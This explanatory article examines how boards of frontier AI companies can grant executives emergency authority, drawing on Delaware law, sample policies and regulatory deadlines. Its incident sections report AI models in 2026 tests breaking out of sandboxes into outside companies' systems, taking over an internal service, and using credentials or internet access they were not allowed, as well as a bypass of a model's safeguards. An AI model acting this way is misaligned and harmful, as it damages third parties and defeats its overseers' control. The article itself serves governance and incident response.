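# Emergency authority for executives and board ratification in companies that build advanced AI

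## What does it mean to authorise emergency action in advance?

Emergency authority is power that a company's board of directors grants in advance so that executives can take named actions in a defined emergency without first asking the board. Afterwards, the directors review the executives' actions and decide whether to ratify them, which means adopting them as the company's own acts, as if the board had authorised them from the start. Public agencies and hospitals include such grants in their ordinary policies. The grants are particularly relevant to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a thief may copy a model, or a model may act outside the environment its operators set for it, and someone may have to decide what to do before the directors can meet.

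### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect the directors and vote on a few large questions. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs Google's parent company and Anthropic among many others, holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director with or without giving a reason. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own account of its company law, some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's approval.

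Everything else belongs to the board. Under the Delaware statute, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its directors, so they can direct other people to manage the company rather than do it themselves. They can also form committees of one or more directors and give those committees much of the board's power. How far either kind of delegation may go is a separate legal question.

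At a frontier AI company, directors can be less directly accountable to shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes one such arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. An entity controlled by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. So after an emergency, Anthropic's executives answer to a board whose members were mostly chosen by the trust.

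The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day, and can also dismiss them. Under the bylaws of Alphabet (2022), the parent of Google DeepMind, a majority of the board can remove any officer with or without cause. Many documents set out which decisions the board and the chief executive may each make. The Singapore Institute of Directors' *eGuide to CG Code*, a commentary on that country's corporate governance code, says the board should tell management in writing which matters need board approval and can leave the normal running of the business to management.

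Two documents usually set out in advance who may decide what. One lists the decisions reserved for the board. The other, a schedule of delegated authorities, shows how much money each officer or committee may commit. The Post Office's *Delegated Authorities* (2024) is a clear example of such a schedule, from a British company owned by a government department. Each row is a type of decision, and each column is a person or body that might take it. The chief executive can approve operating spending of up to £5 million and can delegate smaller limits to others. The board decides on larger amounts. A transaction of more than £50 million also needs the government's consent if it falls outside the ordinary course of business and the company's strategic plan.

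The list of reserved decisions can be very wide. Mitie's *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2025), from a British listed company, includes any proposal to stop operating a material part of the business and any decision "likely to have a material impact on the Company from any perspective". Mitie's board normally meets six times a year, with further meetings when the chair wants them. If an AI company used the same wording, shutting down its main computing cluster would very probably count as a decision with a material impact. A chief executive who needed to do so in the middle of the night would have no clear permission unless the board had granted emergency authority in advance.

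### The parts of an emergency grant

A complete grant of emergency authority has seven parts, four of which bind the executive during the emergency. The trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone can use the power. The permitted actions are what the executive may then do. The spending cap is the most the executive may spend or commit without further board approval. The time window is how long the action, or the authority behind it, lasts unless the board renews it.

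The remaining parts govern what happens once someone has acted. Notice is the duty to tell the directors that an executive has used the power, and how soon. Ratification is the board's vote to adopt the act. After-the-fact review is an examination of how the executive used the authority, and it is separate from ratification because a board may reasonably adopt an act and still criticise the person who took it. (A board might ratify a shutdown because reversing it would make matters worse, and also conclude that the executive ignored an easier remedy.)

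Some grants add dual approval, a rule that two named people must agree before either can act. Under Liverpool Women's Hospital's *Schedule of Delegation* (2025), for example, the chair exercises emergency powers together with the chief executive and reports to the next board meeting.

Real grants seldom contain all seven parts. Two Californian public bodies publish theirs in full. Grossmont Healthcare District's is *Authority of CEO During Emergency Declaration* (2023). The grant from SANDAG, San Diego's regional planning agency, is a clause in its *Delegation of Authority* policy, which its board last amended in April 2025.

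| Part | Grossmont Healthcare District | SANDAG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A government has declared an emergency or issued a public health order, and the board cannot act in time | In the opinion of the chief executive or a designee, injury to people, significant damage to property or protected habitats, or interruption of a public service will occur without immediate action |
| Permitted actions | Close facilities, request government help, sign contracts, hire temporary workers, rent equipment, buy supplies, and do whatever else is imminently necessary to protect life and property | All actions necessary to prevent significant loss or a shutdown of public services, or to deal with a threat to health, safety or property |
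| Spending cap | $25,000 | None |
| Time window | As long as the declaration or order is in effect | None |
| Whom to consult | Board president and vice president, if available | Chair of the board |
| Notice | Report to the board and the public at the next regular meeting, or at an earlier special one | Prompt word to board members, then a report at the next regular meeting |
| Ratification | The board votes, and an act it does not ratify is void | The chief executive seeks it; the policy has no rule for a refusal |
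| After-the-fact review | None | None |

Grossmont's and SANDAG's policies differ most in their triggers. Grossmont's chief executive cannot start the emergency, because a government has to declare it first. That requirement is a strong protection against abuse, but it would be nearly useless to an AI company, since no government will have declared an emergency when someone begins copying a model. SANDAG's trigger works at any hour, but it depends on the opinion of the person who gains the power, or of someone that person has designated. A frontier AI company needs a trigger that its own staff can observe quickly and that a director could later check.

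Loose wording weakens the other parts as well. Grossmont's text does not make clear whether its $25,000 cap applies to each contract or to all of them together. Its list of permitted actions ends in a clause so broad that it makes the other items redundant. Neither body has a fixed end date, although ORIC, the Australian regulator of Indigenous corporations, advises in *Delegating board powers* that any resolution to delegate should make clear the powers, who receives them, and when the delegation starts and ends.

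The usefulness of a duty to consult the chair depends on who the chair is. Alphabet's bylaws normally bar the chair from holding any other office in the company, so a chief executive who consults the chair there is consulting someone outside management. At Anthropic, the chair, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president. Consulting her would bring in a second senior executive, which may well improve the decision but is not a check from outside management.

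A grant of authority also has to name someone who will be available. Under SANDAG's policy, the chief executive's delegated authority passes automatically to the chief financial officer when business has to go ahead in the chief executive's absence.

### Four arrangements that look alike

People sometimes use "emergency powers" for several different things. What separates them is mostly when the permission arrives, and from whom.

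Ordinary delegation is standing permission for routine business and does not require an emergency. For example, SANDAG's chief executive can make agreements of up to $300,000 per project in a financial year that are outside the budget, provided the overall budget still balances. The chief executive sends the board a written summary of these agreements each month, but the board does not vote on them.

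Emergency authority granted in advance also exists before the act, but it cannot be used until the trigger occurs. Suppose the state declares an emergency because of a wildfire. Grossmont's chief executive consults the board's president, closes a public building that afternoon, and puts the closure to the board at its next meeting. The chief executive already had permission when the building closed, though it was provisional.

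When someone ratifies an unauthorised act later, the person who acted had no permission at the time. The United States government defines these terms in its purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Under the FAR's *Ratification of unauthorized commitments* (2026), an unauthorised commitment is an agreement that is not binding on the government, solely because the official who made it lacked the authority. Ratification is approval by an official who has that authority. An engineer with no power to sign contracts who orders replacement pumps during a flood has made such a commitment, and the supplier must hope that someone senior approves it. Under the same rules, agencies should prevent the need for ratification as far as they can, so it is a remedy for mistakes and a poor basis for planning.

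Ratification can mean approving acts that the approver had conditionally allowed, as Grossmont's board does, or acts that nobody had allowed, as the American contracting official does. An executive who halts a cluster is in a much more comfortable position in the first case, even if the minutes of the later meeting read the same.

The remaining arrangement is a board meeting at short notice, where the directors decide and no executive needs special power. At Alphabet, the chair, the chief executive, the secretary or any two directors can call a special meeting on 24 hours' notice by telephone or email. The notice generally does not have to state the purpose, and directors can attend by telephone. For a decision to be valid, a majority of the authorised number of directors must take part, which is called a quorum. On a board of five, the minimum Alphabet allows, three directors could meet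 and two of them could carry the vote.

The board can meet on less than 24 hours' notice if directors waive the requirement, which they can do before or after the meeting. A director who joins the call has normally waived notice by joining, so the board could meet within the hour if every director answers the phone. If even one director neither joins nor signs a waiver, the full 24 hours' notice applies. The board can also act by written consent without meeting, but every director has to agree, so one director who is unreachable on a long flight can prevent it.

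The Delaware Code allows something close to emergency authority. A director can sign a consent that takes effect when a stated event happens, as long as that is within 60 days, and can revoke it at any time before it takes effect. A board could in principle use such consents to approve a particular shutdown in advance. The directors would still make the decision themselves, and they would have to sign again every 60 days to keep the approval in place.

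### Restrictive and expansive actions

Emergency actions at an AI company fall into two groups by their effect on the AI systems. A restrictive action reduces what the systems can do or who can reach them. The research agenda *Corporate Governance for Frontier AI Labs* lists pausing research and recalling deployed models among the procedures that an incident might trigger. Both are restrictive, as are halting a training run and cancelling an AI agent's passwords.

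An expansive action increases capability, access or exposure. Examples are releasing a model ahead of schedule and waiving a safeguard that normally stands between a model and its users.

An action can be restrictive or expansive whatever its cost or motive. Stopping a large cluster is restrictive, however expensive it is. Letting an outside forensics firm into the company's systems to investigate a theft is expansive because it widens access, even though the executive is trying to protect those systems. Boards may have reason to set different rules for the two groups.

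### An invented case

*Corporate Governance for Frontier AI Labs* proposes, among other methods of risk assessment, that senior managers role-play the company's response to an invented severe scenario.

It is 02:00 on a Saturday at a frontier AI company. Monitoring suggests that someone or something is copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also suggests that an internal AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on the company's systems, is using credentials that the company did not give it. Halting the computing cluster would be costly. The board can meet in 18 hours.

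## How fast do AI emergencies move, compared with a board?

The board in the invented case can meet in 18 hours, less than the 24 hours' notice that Alphabet's bylaws normally require. Whether that is fast enough depends on the emergency. AI companies have had several emergencies since 2025, and for some of these emergencies the public record shows how long people took to notice the problem and how long they then took to stop it.

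### The order of 12 June 2026

The case with the most exact timings began outside the company. On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as two versions of the same underlying model, Fable for general use with strong safeguards and Mythos for a few trusted cybersecurity partners. On Thursday night Amazon told American officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

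Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 13:00 Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a national security threat but gave no details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026). Amodei had argued that the bypass was narrow.

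The 90 minutes passed and the models stayed online. Anthropic received the directive at 17:21, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as a letter from the Commerce Department requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script tested the connection about once a minute, lost access to Fable at 21:59.

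That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive, and just under nine hours after the phone call. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic's leaders faced two decisions that Friday, and a board would have been useful only for the first. In the 90 minutes, they could choose whether to withdraw a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Directors would normally want a say in that, but a meeting called with 24 hours' notice would have come far too late. After 17:21 the company had to obey a legal order, and its leaders mainly had to decide how to carry it out. The accounts by Axios, Nolan and Anthropic don't mention a board meeting at either point.

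A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause access. Anthropic's later tests showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws, which supports its technical case. Both the source and Anthropic may be right, in which case the most damaging decision of the day was a refusal to act, and a grant of emergency authority that only permits executives to act would not have affected it.

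### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of an internal test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report is very different from that of the June order. The models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover this came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. Staff stopped the active tests soon after looking into it. On 20 July they connected the alert with a breach that Hugging Face had already announced, told Hugging Face, and put the first containment measures in place. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model responsible on 25 July.

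Staff needed about a day to respond once they understood what was happening, but understanding it took much longer. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent get internet access that it wasn't allowed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and they shut it down. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

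A board that could meet at 24 hours' notice would have had time to meet many times between 27 June and 11 July. It would have had little to discuss, because the people closest to the problem had not recognised it as an emergency. The on-call staff made the most important decision on 27 June, and giving the chief executive extra authority would not have changed that decision unless someone had told the chief executive about the problem.

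The test kept running in June when staff were unsure, but OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is just about long enough to convene a board on Alphabet's terms, though there would be little reason to wait for one when staff can pause a test in half an hour.

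During the response, teams reported regularly to executives. Published accounts describe directors' involvement later. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company's Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, was overseeing the review. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

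OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic began the search on Thursday 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day, when its only evidence was suspicious transcripts. It identified the three incidents on Friday, notified the organisations on Monday, and published its account the following Thursday.

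The halt was quick partly because pausing a set of internal tests only delays some research, whereas withdrawing Fable meant switching off a widely used product. A board should expect its executives to act quickly when a restriction would disrupt the business little and to hesitate when it would disrupt it a lot, which is also when they are most likely to want the directors' backing.

Harm that goes undetected for months can still happen quickly. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the exposure lasted roughly an hour and affected 15 outside systems before another organisation's automatic defences ended it. No one at Anthropic, whether an engineer or a director, made a decision that helped stop it.

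Meta and Google have had similar incidents, but neither company has a public timeline of onset, detection and containment like OpenAI's. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). It told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would issue a full retrospective. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, as Willison (2026) noted.

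In several of these cases, the first useful warning came from outside the company. Amazon's report preceded the June order, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. An emergency trigger that relied only on the company's own monitoring would have missed all three.

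### Faulty updates to public products

When an update to a public chatbot goes wrong, users usually notice quickly. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI says it started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

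A board could have met before the restoration began, but there seems to have been little reason for it to. Returning to last week's model is an ordinary operating decision that takes little effort and is easy to reverse.

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, has had three well-known failures. At about 03:15 Pacific time on 14 May 2025 someone made an unauthorised change to its instructions, and it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI published the time of the change but not the times of discovery or reversal. The company gave more detail about the following July, when Grok produced antisemitic posts. A faulty update went live at about 23:00 on 7 July, staff noticed the results the next morning, and the code was active for about 16 hours in all.

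The third failure lasted longer. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, some of them children. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying users, and on 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. There is no public account of when staff first saw the problem or who chose to leave the feature running.

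| Event | Onset to recognition | Recognition to first containment | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About three days | Hours | OpenAI staff, not named |
| Grok, May 2025 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Grok, July 2025 | Overnight | Less than a day | Not published |
| Grok images, January 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
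| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Does not apply | Just under 9 hours from the demand, 4 hours 38 minutes from the order | Commerce Department, after Anthropic declined to withdraw the models |
| OpenAI's models in Hugging Face, July 2026 | Eight days | About a day | Responders, who reported to executives |
| Anthropic's tests, April to July 2026 | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | Same day | Anthropic staff, not named |
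| Meta's and Google's tests, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

In every incident with published timings, the company took its first containment step within about a day of recognizing the problem. A board that needed its full 24 hours' notice would therefore have met at the end of the response or after it. The sample is small and may make the industry look faster than it is, since a company that responded slowly has less reason to publish a timeline.

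### The shortest lawful route to a board decision

Delaware law does not fix a notice period for board meetings, so each company sets one in its bylaws. At Alphabet, the 24 hours' notice becomes four days if it goes by post. An emailed notice counts from when the company sends it, so a director cannot delay the meeting by failing to read it. A caller can also leave a message with someone at the director's office who is likely to pass it on promptly. Regular meetings need five business days' notice, so they are useful in an emergency only if one is already due.

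Joining a call normally waives notice, so a board can legally meet as soon as every director is on the line. But a director who joins solely to object that the meeting is not lawfully convened does not waive notice. One director can therefore force a delay of 24 hours, but no longer, because the majority can go ahead after proper notice.

Written consent can be just as fast, since directors can give it electronically, but it must be unanimous, so one undecided director can block it. A meeting held on proper notice needs only a quorum and a majority of those present. Alphabet measures its quorum against the authorised number of directors, so empty seats make it harder to reach. Delaware law lets a company's bylaws reduce the quorum to as little as a third of the board. Emergency bylaws can relax the rules further, but only in the kinds of catastrophe the statute defines.

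A committee can act even faster. Alphabet's committees follow the same rules on notice, quorum and consent as the full board, so a committee of one director can decide as soon as that director answers the phone. The board can also name alternates to replace an absent member. Such a committee looks like the easiest way to bring a director into a decision at two in the morning, as long as the board may lawfully hand that decision to a committee.

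In the invented case, suppose the company's secretary emails every director at 02:00 on Saturday. Under rules like Alphabet's, the board can hold a valid meeting at 02:00 on Sunday if a quorum attends. It can meet at 20:00 on Saturday, the 18-hour mark, only if every director attends or all those absent have waived notice. With luck, it might meet as early as 03:00 on Saturday.

A board that lawfully meets at 03:00 may not know enough for the meeting to be useful. OpenAI's responders had the evidence in front of them and still did not connect the alert with Hugging Face until the next day. Directors who join a call an hour into an emergency will know only what the executives tell them, and the executives may not know much. The directors could still approve a temporary halt, but they would be poorly placed to decide anything that is hard to undo.

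### Deadlines set from outside

Regulators also set deadlines, which can make an event feel more urgent than it is. Four sets of rules matter most to a frontier AI company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

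The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets deadlines for a company's first report of harm involving its model. The time allowed depends on the harm and starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

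The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires publicly traded companies to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which it must do without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The Attorney General can postpone disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety.

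A board that meets six times a year, as Mitie's normally does, has about 61 days between meetings. If an incident is equally likely to happen on any day, dividing each deadline in days by 61 gives the chance that a scheduled meeting comes before the report is due.

| Rule | Event that sets it off | Time allowed | Chance that a scheduled meeting comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 2% |
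| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3% |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | 5% |
| SEC rule | Company decides a cyber incident is material | 4 business days | 7–10% |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 8% |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | 16% |
| EU Code | Other serious harm | 15 days | 25% |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | 25% |

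So each of these reports will usually fall due before the next scheduled board meeting, but the company can hold a special meeting before nearly all of them are due. Even the 24-hour limit leaves time for a call that all the directors join, and a company with three days or more can give full notice, hold the meeting and still finish its report on time. A reporting deadline is therefore rarely a reason for executives to act without the directors, though it is a good reason to tell them quickly.

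The definitions can also exclude events that a company would treat as an emergency. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The copying in the invented case would probably not meet that test on Saturday morning. The AI agent's behaviour might qualify separately if the agent was deceiving the company to get round its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Under the EU Code, a company that confirmed the theft at 02:00 on Saturday would have until 02:00 on Thursday to report it. If it also decided on Saturday that the incident was material, the SEC's deadline of four business days would fall on Thursday too. A company that used legal deadlines to decide what counts as an emergency might conclude that it had until Thursday, even though the copying could be finished by Saturday morning.

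### What has to happen within hours

An event needs action within hours if the harm grows or becomes permanent while people wait. Ongoing copying of model weights meets this test because the company cannot recall the weights once they have left. So does an agent active in somebody else's systems. A government demand with a 90-minute deadline also meets it, whatever the merits of the demand, because failing to answer may have the same result as refusing.

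Telling a victim is also urgent, because the victim may need to change passwords or close a route that is still open. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations on the Monday. It had already stopped the tests, which limited the danger, but a weekend is a long time to leave a company unaware that its credentials have leaked. It seems neither notification should have waited for a board.

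Other decisions made during an emergency seem urgent but could wait. Restarting is the clearest example. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after it shut down the compromised service, and agents were back on the internet by the following day. Restarting a test is an expansive action, and a delay would mainly have meant lost research time. If the company had waited even a week, a board or one of its committees could have asked what had caused the incident and whether anyone else had seen signs of it, and the team that had noticed the disallowed internet access in May could have answered.

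Once someone has made the first temporary halt, directors also have ample time to take part in decisions about long pauses. In late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind while it tested its safeguards. Anthropic's delay of its next large training run, announced in November 2026, was also a matter of weeks. Directors have time to take part in the investigation after an incident too. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, gave METR an initial eight weeks to examine the test incidents.

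At 02:00 on Saturday, the executive in the invented case has to decide whether to cut off the copying, cancel the agent's credentials and halt the cluster. If halting is a mistake, the company loses up to 18 hours of computing before the board can reverse it. The board can begin its meeting that evening by deciding when to restart the cluster.

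## What may a board delegate, and what must it keep?

A Delaware board can let its chief executive halt a computing cluster without asking anyone, but it generally cannot give up its own power to restart the cluster or withdraw that authority. The law on this comes from disputes about takeovers, casinos and executive pay, so applying it to an AI emergency takes some inference.

### Officers and committees

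Executives get their power from section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, which lets a board direct other people to manage the company. Under section 122(5), any delegation to an officer or agent remains subject to section 141(a), so the board must remain able to direct that person.

Under Section 141(c), a committee of directors can have nearly all the board's powers. In companies formed since July 1996, a committee cannot adopt, amend or repeal bylaws, and it cannot approve or recommend anything that the statute requires shareholders to vote on, except the election or removal of directors. A committee could therefore halt a training run, withdraw a model or hire investigators at short notice, but it could not agree to sell substantially all the company's assets to a rescuer or write emergency bylaws.

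Section 141(c) does not require a committee's members to be independent of management. A chief executive with a seat on the board, as Dario Amodei has at Anthropic, could legally be a committee's only member. That would give the chief executive almost the full power of the board without adding any check. A board that wants a second opinion on overnight emergency decisions should appoint an outside director to the committee.

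### Where delegation becomes abdication

In 1990 DSC Communications, a Texan maker of telecoms equipment, gave its chief executive, James Donald, a contract that put him in charge of the company's general management. If he decided in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, and the board did not put this right, he could treat himself as dismissed and collect a large payment. A shareholder, C.L. Grimes, asked the board to cancel these terms. The board refused, and Grimes sued, arguing that the directors had handed their duties to Donald.

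In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that shareholders can sue over this kind of abdication but held that Grimes had not shown one. DSC's board could still overrule Donald, though it might have to pay to do so. The court pointed out that every business decision narrows later choices. For example, a company that has decided to make bricks is less free to make bottles.

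Courts have been stricter when a board gave up the final say. Laster (2024), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, reviewed these cases in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. The usual test, from a 1956 case, is whether an arrangement removes the directors' duty to use their own best judgement "in a very substantial way".

| Case | What the board gave away | What it kept | Result |
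| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Canal Capital* (1992) | Management of the company's investments, to an outside firm | The right to cancel at any time | Allowed |
| *Grimes* (1996) | General management, to the chief executive | Control of strategy, at a possible cost of up to $20 million | Allowed |
| *Field* (1949) | The price of an exchange of shares, to an appraiser | An upper and a lower limit | Invalid |
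| *Clarke* (1969) | Whether to sell all the company's assets and on what terms, to two officers | A minimum price | Invalid |
| *Quickturn* (1998) | A new board's power to remove a takeover defence for the benefit of a hostile bidder | The same power after six months | Invalid |
| *Bally's* (1997) | Control of the company's only casino, to a management firm | The right to end the contract, but only with a lawyer's opinion that the directors' duties required it | Claim could proceed |
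| *Politan* (2023) | Nothing formally, but the chief executive could collect up to $1 billion if a third of the board changed | The right to nominate new directors, at that price | Claim could proceed |

An emergency grant resembles *Canal Capital* if the board can revoke it at any time and reverse what the executive has done. It starts to resemble *Quickturn* if the directors promise not to interfere for a fixed period. A rule that keeps the cluster off until the head of security certifies that it is safe would raise the problem in *Bally's*, because someone other than the board would decide when the board could act. A company that wants such a lock can put it in its charter, since section 141(a) allows the charter to move powers away from the board. Charter changes normally need a shareholder vote, so the company would have to make the change well before an emergency.

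In *Clarke*, the board had set a minimum price, but the judge objected that the officers' view of the company's interest might differ from the board's. For the same reason, a $50 million spending cap would probably not validate a clause that let a chief executive, in a crisis, sell the company's main model and the business built on it.

Halting a cluster for a day is a much smaller decision than permanently deleting a model, and the board can undo the halt. Delegating deletion is harder to defend because the board could not reverse a deletion. A board that wants to let executives delete a model should define the circumstances itself or require a director's agreement at the time.

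The board must also keep some decisions after the emergency. In *Obeid v. Hogan* (2016), another case in Laster's review, the judge warned that a board would risk abdicating its authority if it let an officer or an outsider decide what to do with a legal claim brought on the company's behalf. So if a shareholder brings such a claim over an executive's use of emergency authority, the board or a proper committee of directors should decide how the company responds. The general counsel can advise them but should not decide for them.

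### What the company may promise by contract

*Moelis* concerned an investment bank that agreed, the day before its shares began trading, that its board would need written consent from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 categories of action. Laster held in February 2024 that the agreement violated section 141(a), because the directors could manage the company only as far as Moelis let them.

Delaware's legislature responded that year with section 122(18). The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling in January 2026. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court reversed because the shareholder had sued nearly ten years after the agreement was signed, and it did not decide whether the terms were valid. The older cases that Laster reviewed still stand, but section 122(18) now permits many similar agreements with shareholders.

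That section of the Delaware Code lets a company promise a current or prospective shareholder that it will take or avoid particular actions, or that it will get a named person's approval before acting. The promise is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful even as a term of the charter.

An investor worried about safety could use this section to obtain a promise that the company will halt training after a defined incident. A cloud provider that holds shares could use it to obtain a right to approve any long shutdown of the cluster. An executive might then follow the board's emergency grant exactly and still put the company in breach of contract. A board therefore needs to check its existing promises to investors before it tells executives what they may do.

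Founders who are both shareholders and executives are a harder case. The two roles can easily overlap, as they did for Ken Moelis, who was his bank's founder, chairman and chief executive. Section 122(18) covers contracts with shareholders in their capacity as shareholders, while delegations to officers remain subject to section 141(a). A founder might try to use a shareholder agreement to stop the board from reversing the founder's own emergency decisions. Even if the statute let the board agree to this, a court could still ask whether the directors had breached their duties by agreeing, because Delaware judges review both whether a company had the legal power to act and how its directors used that power.

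### Would an AI incident count as a catastrophe?

Section 110 of the Delaware Code lets a board adopt emergency bylaws. During a qualifying emergency, these override the company's charter, its ordinary bylaws, and other parts of the company statute. They can allow any officer or director to call a meeting, make whoever attends a quorum, and name officers who will count as directors if too few directors are available.

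The qualifying emergencies are an attack on the United States or on a place where the company does business or usually holds its meetings, a nuclear disaster, and any catastrophe "or other similar emergency condition". Catastrophes include a pandemic and a federal declaration of national emergency.

Until 2020, the event also had to make it hard to convene a quorum, so a company whose directors could still meet by telephone could not have used the section. Lawmakers removed that condition during the Covid-19 pandemic. Emergency bylaws now apply during such an event "irrespective of whether a quorum" can readily meet.

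The invented case would probably not qualify. One company's loss of its model weights, however serious, is unlike a war or a pandemic, which disrupts a whole community. The list is open-ended, but the section requires a catastrophe or similar condition to exist already, so the risk of a stolen model causing one later is not enough. An AI agent that had shut down a region's electricity supply would be a much stronger case.

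The reference to national emergencies doesn't help much either. The United States has had at least one declared national emergency in force continuously since 1979, mostly as a basis for sanctions. Read literally, the section would keep emergency bylaws in effect permanently, which lawmakers almost certainly didn't intend.

A company that wrongly relied on section 110 might hold a meeting without a valid quorum and make a defective decision. Ordinary delegation under section 141(a) does not require a catastrophe, and section 110 leaves other lawful emergency powers in place. The executive's authority therefore belongs in an ordinary board resolution, and emergency bylaws can serve as a backup for a disaster in which nobody can reach the directors.

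About a fifth of S&P 500 companies had emergency bylaws by August 2021, according to the law firm Skadden's *Adoption of Emergency Bylaws Continues* (2021). Some are narrower than the statute now allows. AnaptysBio, a Californian biotechnology company, added one in February 2023, and its *Form 8-K* (2023) describes the bylaw's purpose as giving directors and certain officers authority in an emergency that would otherwise prevent a quorum. On that description, the bylaw would not help in the invented case, because the directors can meet in 18 hours.

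Section 110 also provides by default that if a board meeting during a qualifying emergency lacks a quorum, the officers present count as directors, in order of rank, until there are enough. This applies even if the company has never adopted emergency bylaws. A chief executive could therefore sit on the board that judges their own actions. Emergency bylaws can change this rule, and a sensible version would bar anyone who had used emergency authority from counting as a director in this way.

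Anyone who follows emergency bylaws is liable only for wilful misconduct. Outside an emergency covered by those bylaws, an officer has less protection than a director. A company's charter can protect both directors and officers from paying damages for a careless decision, but it cannot protect an officer from a claim by the company, or by shareholders suing on its behalf. So the executive who halts the cluster at 02:00 may face more personal risk than the directors who vote that evening to keep it off, which gives a cautious executive a reason to wait. A board can reduce this risk by promising in advance to pay the executive's legal costs, as far as the law permits.

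### The duty to find out

Organisations need to give power to people with expertise, and must immediately work out how to control those people. Kershaw (2025), in *Where Is the Care in Caremark*, places this tension at the centre of all organisational work. Delaware law deals with it partly through a duty of oversight, named after a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark.

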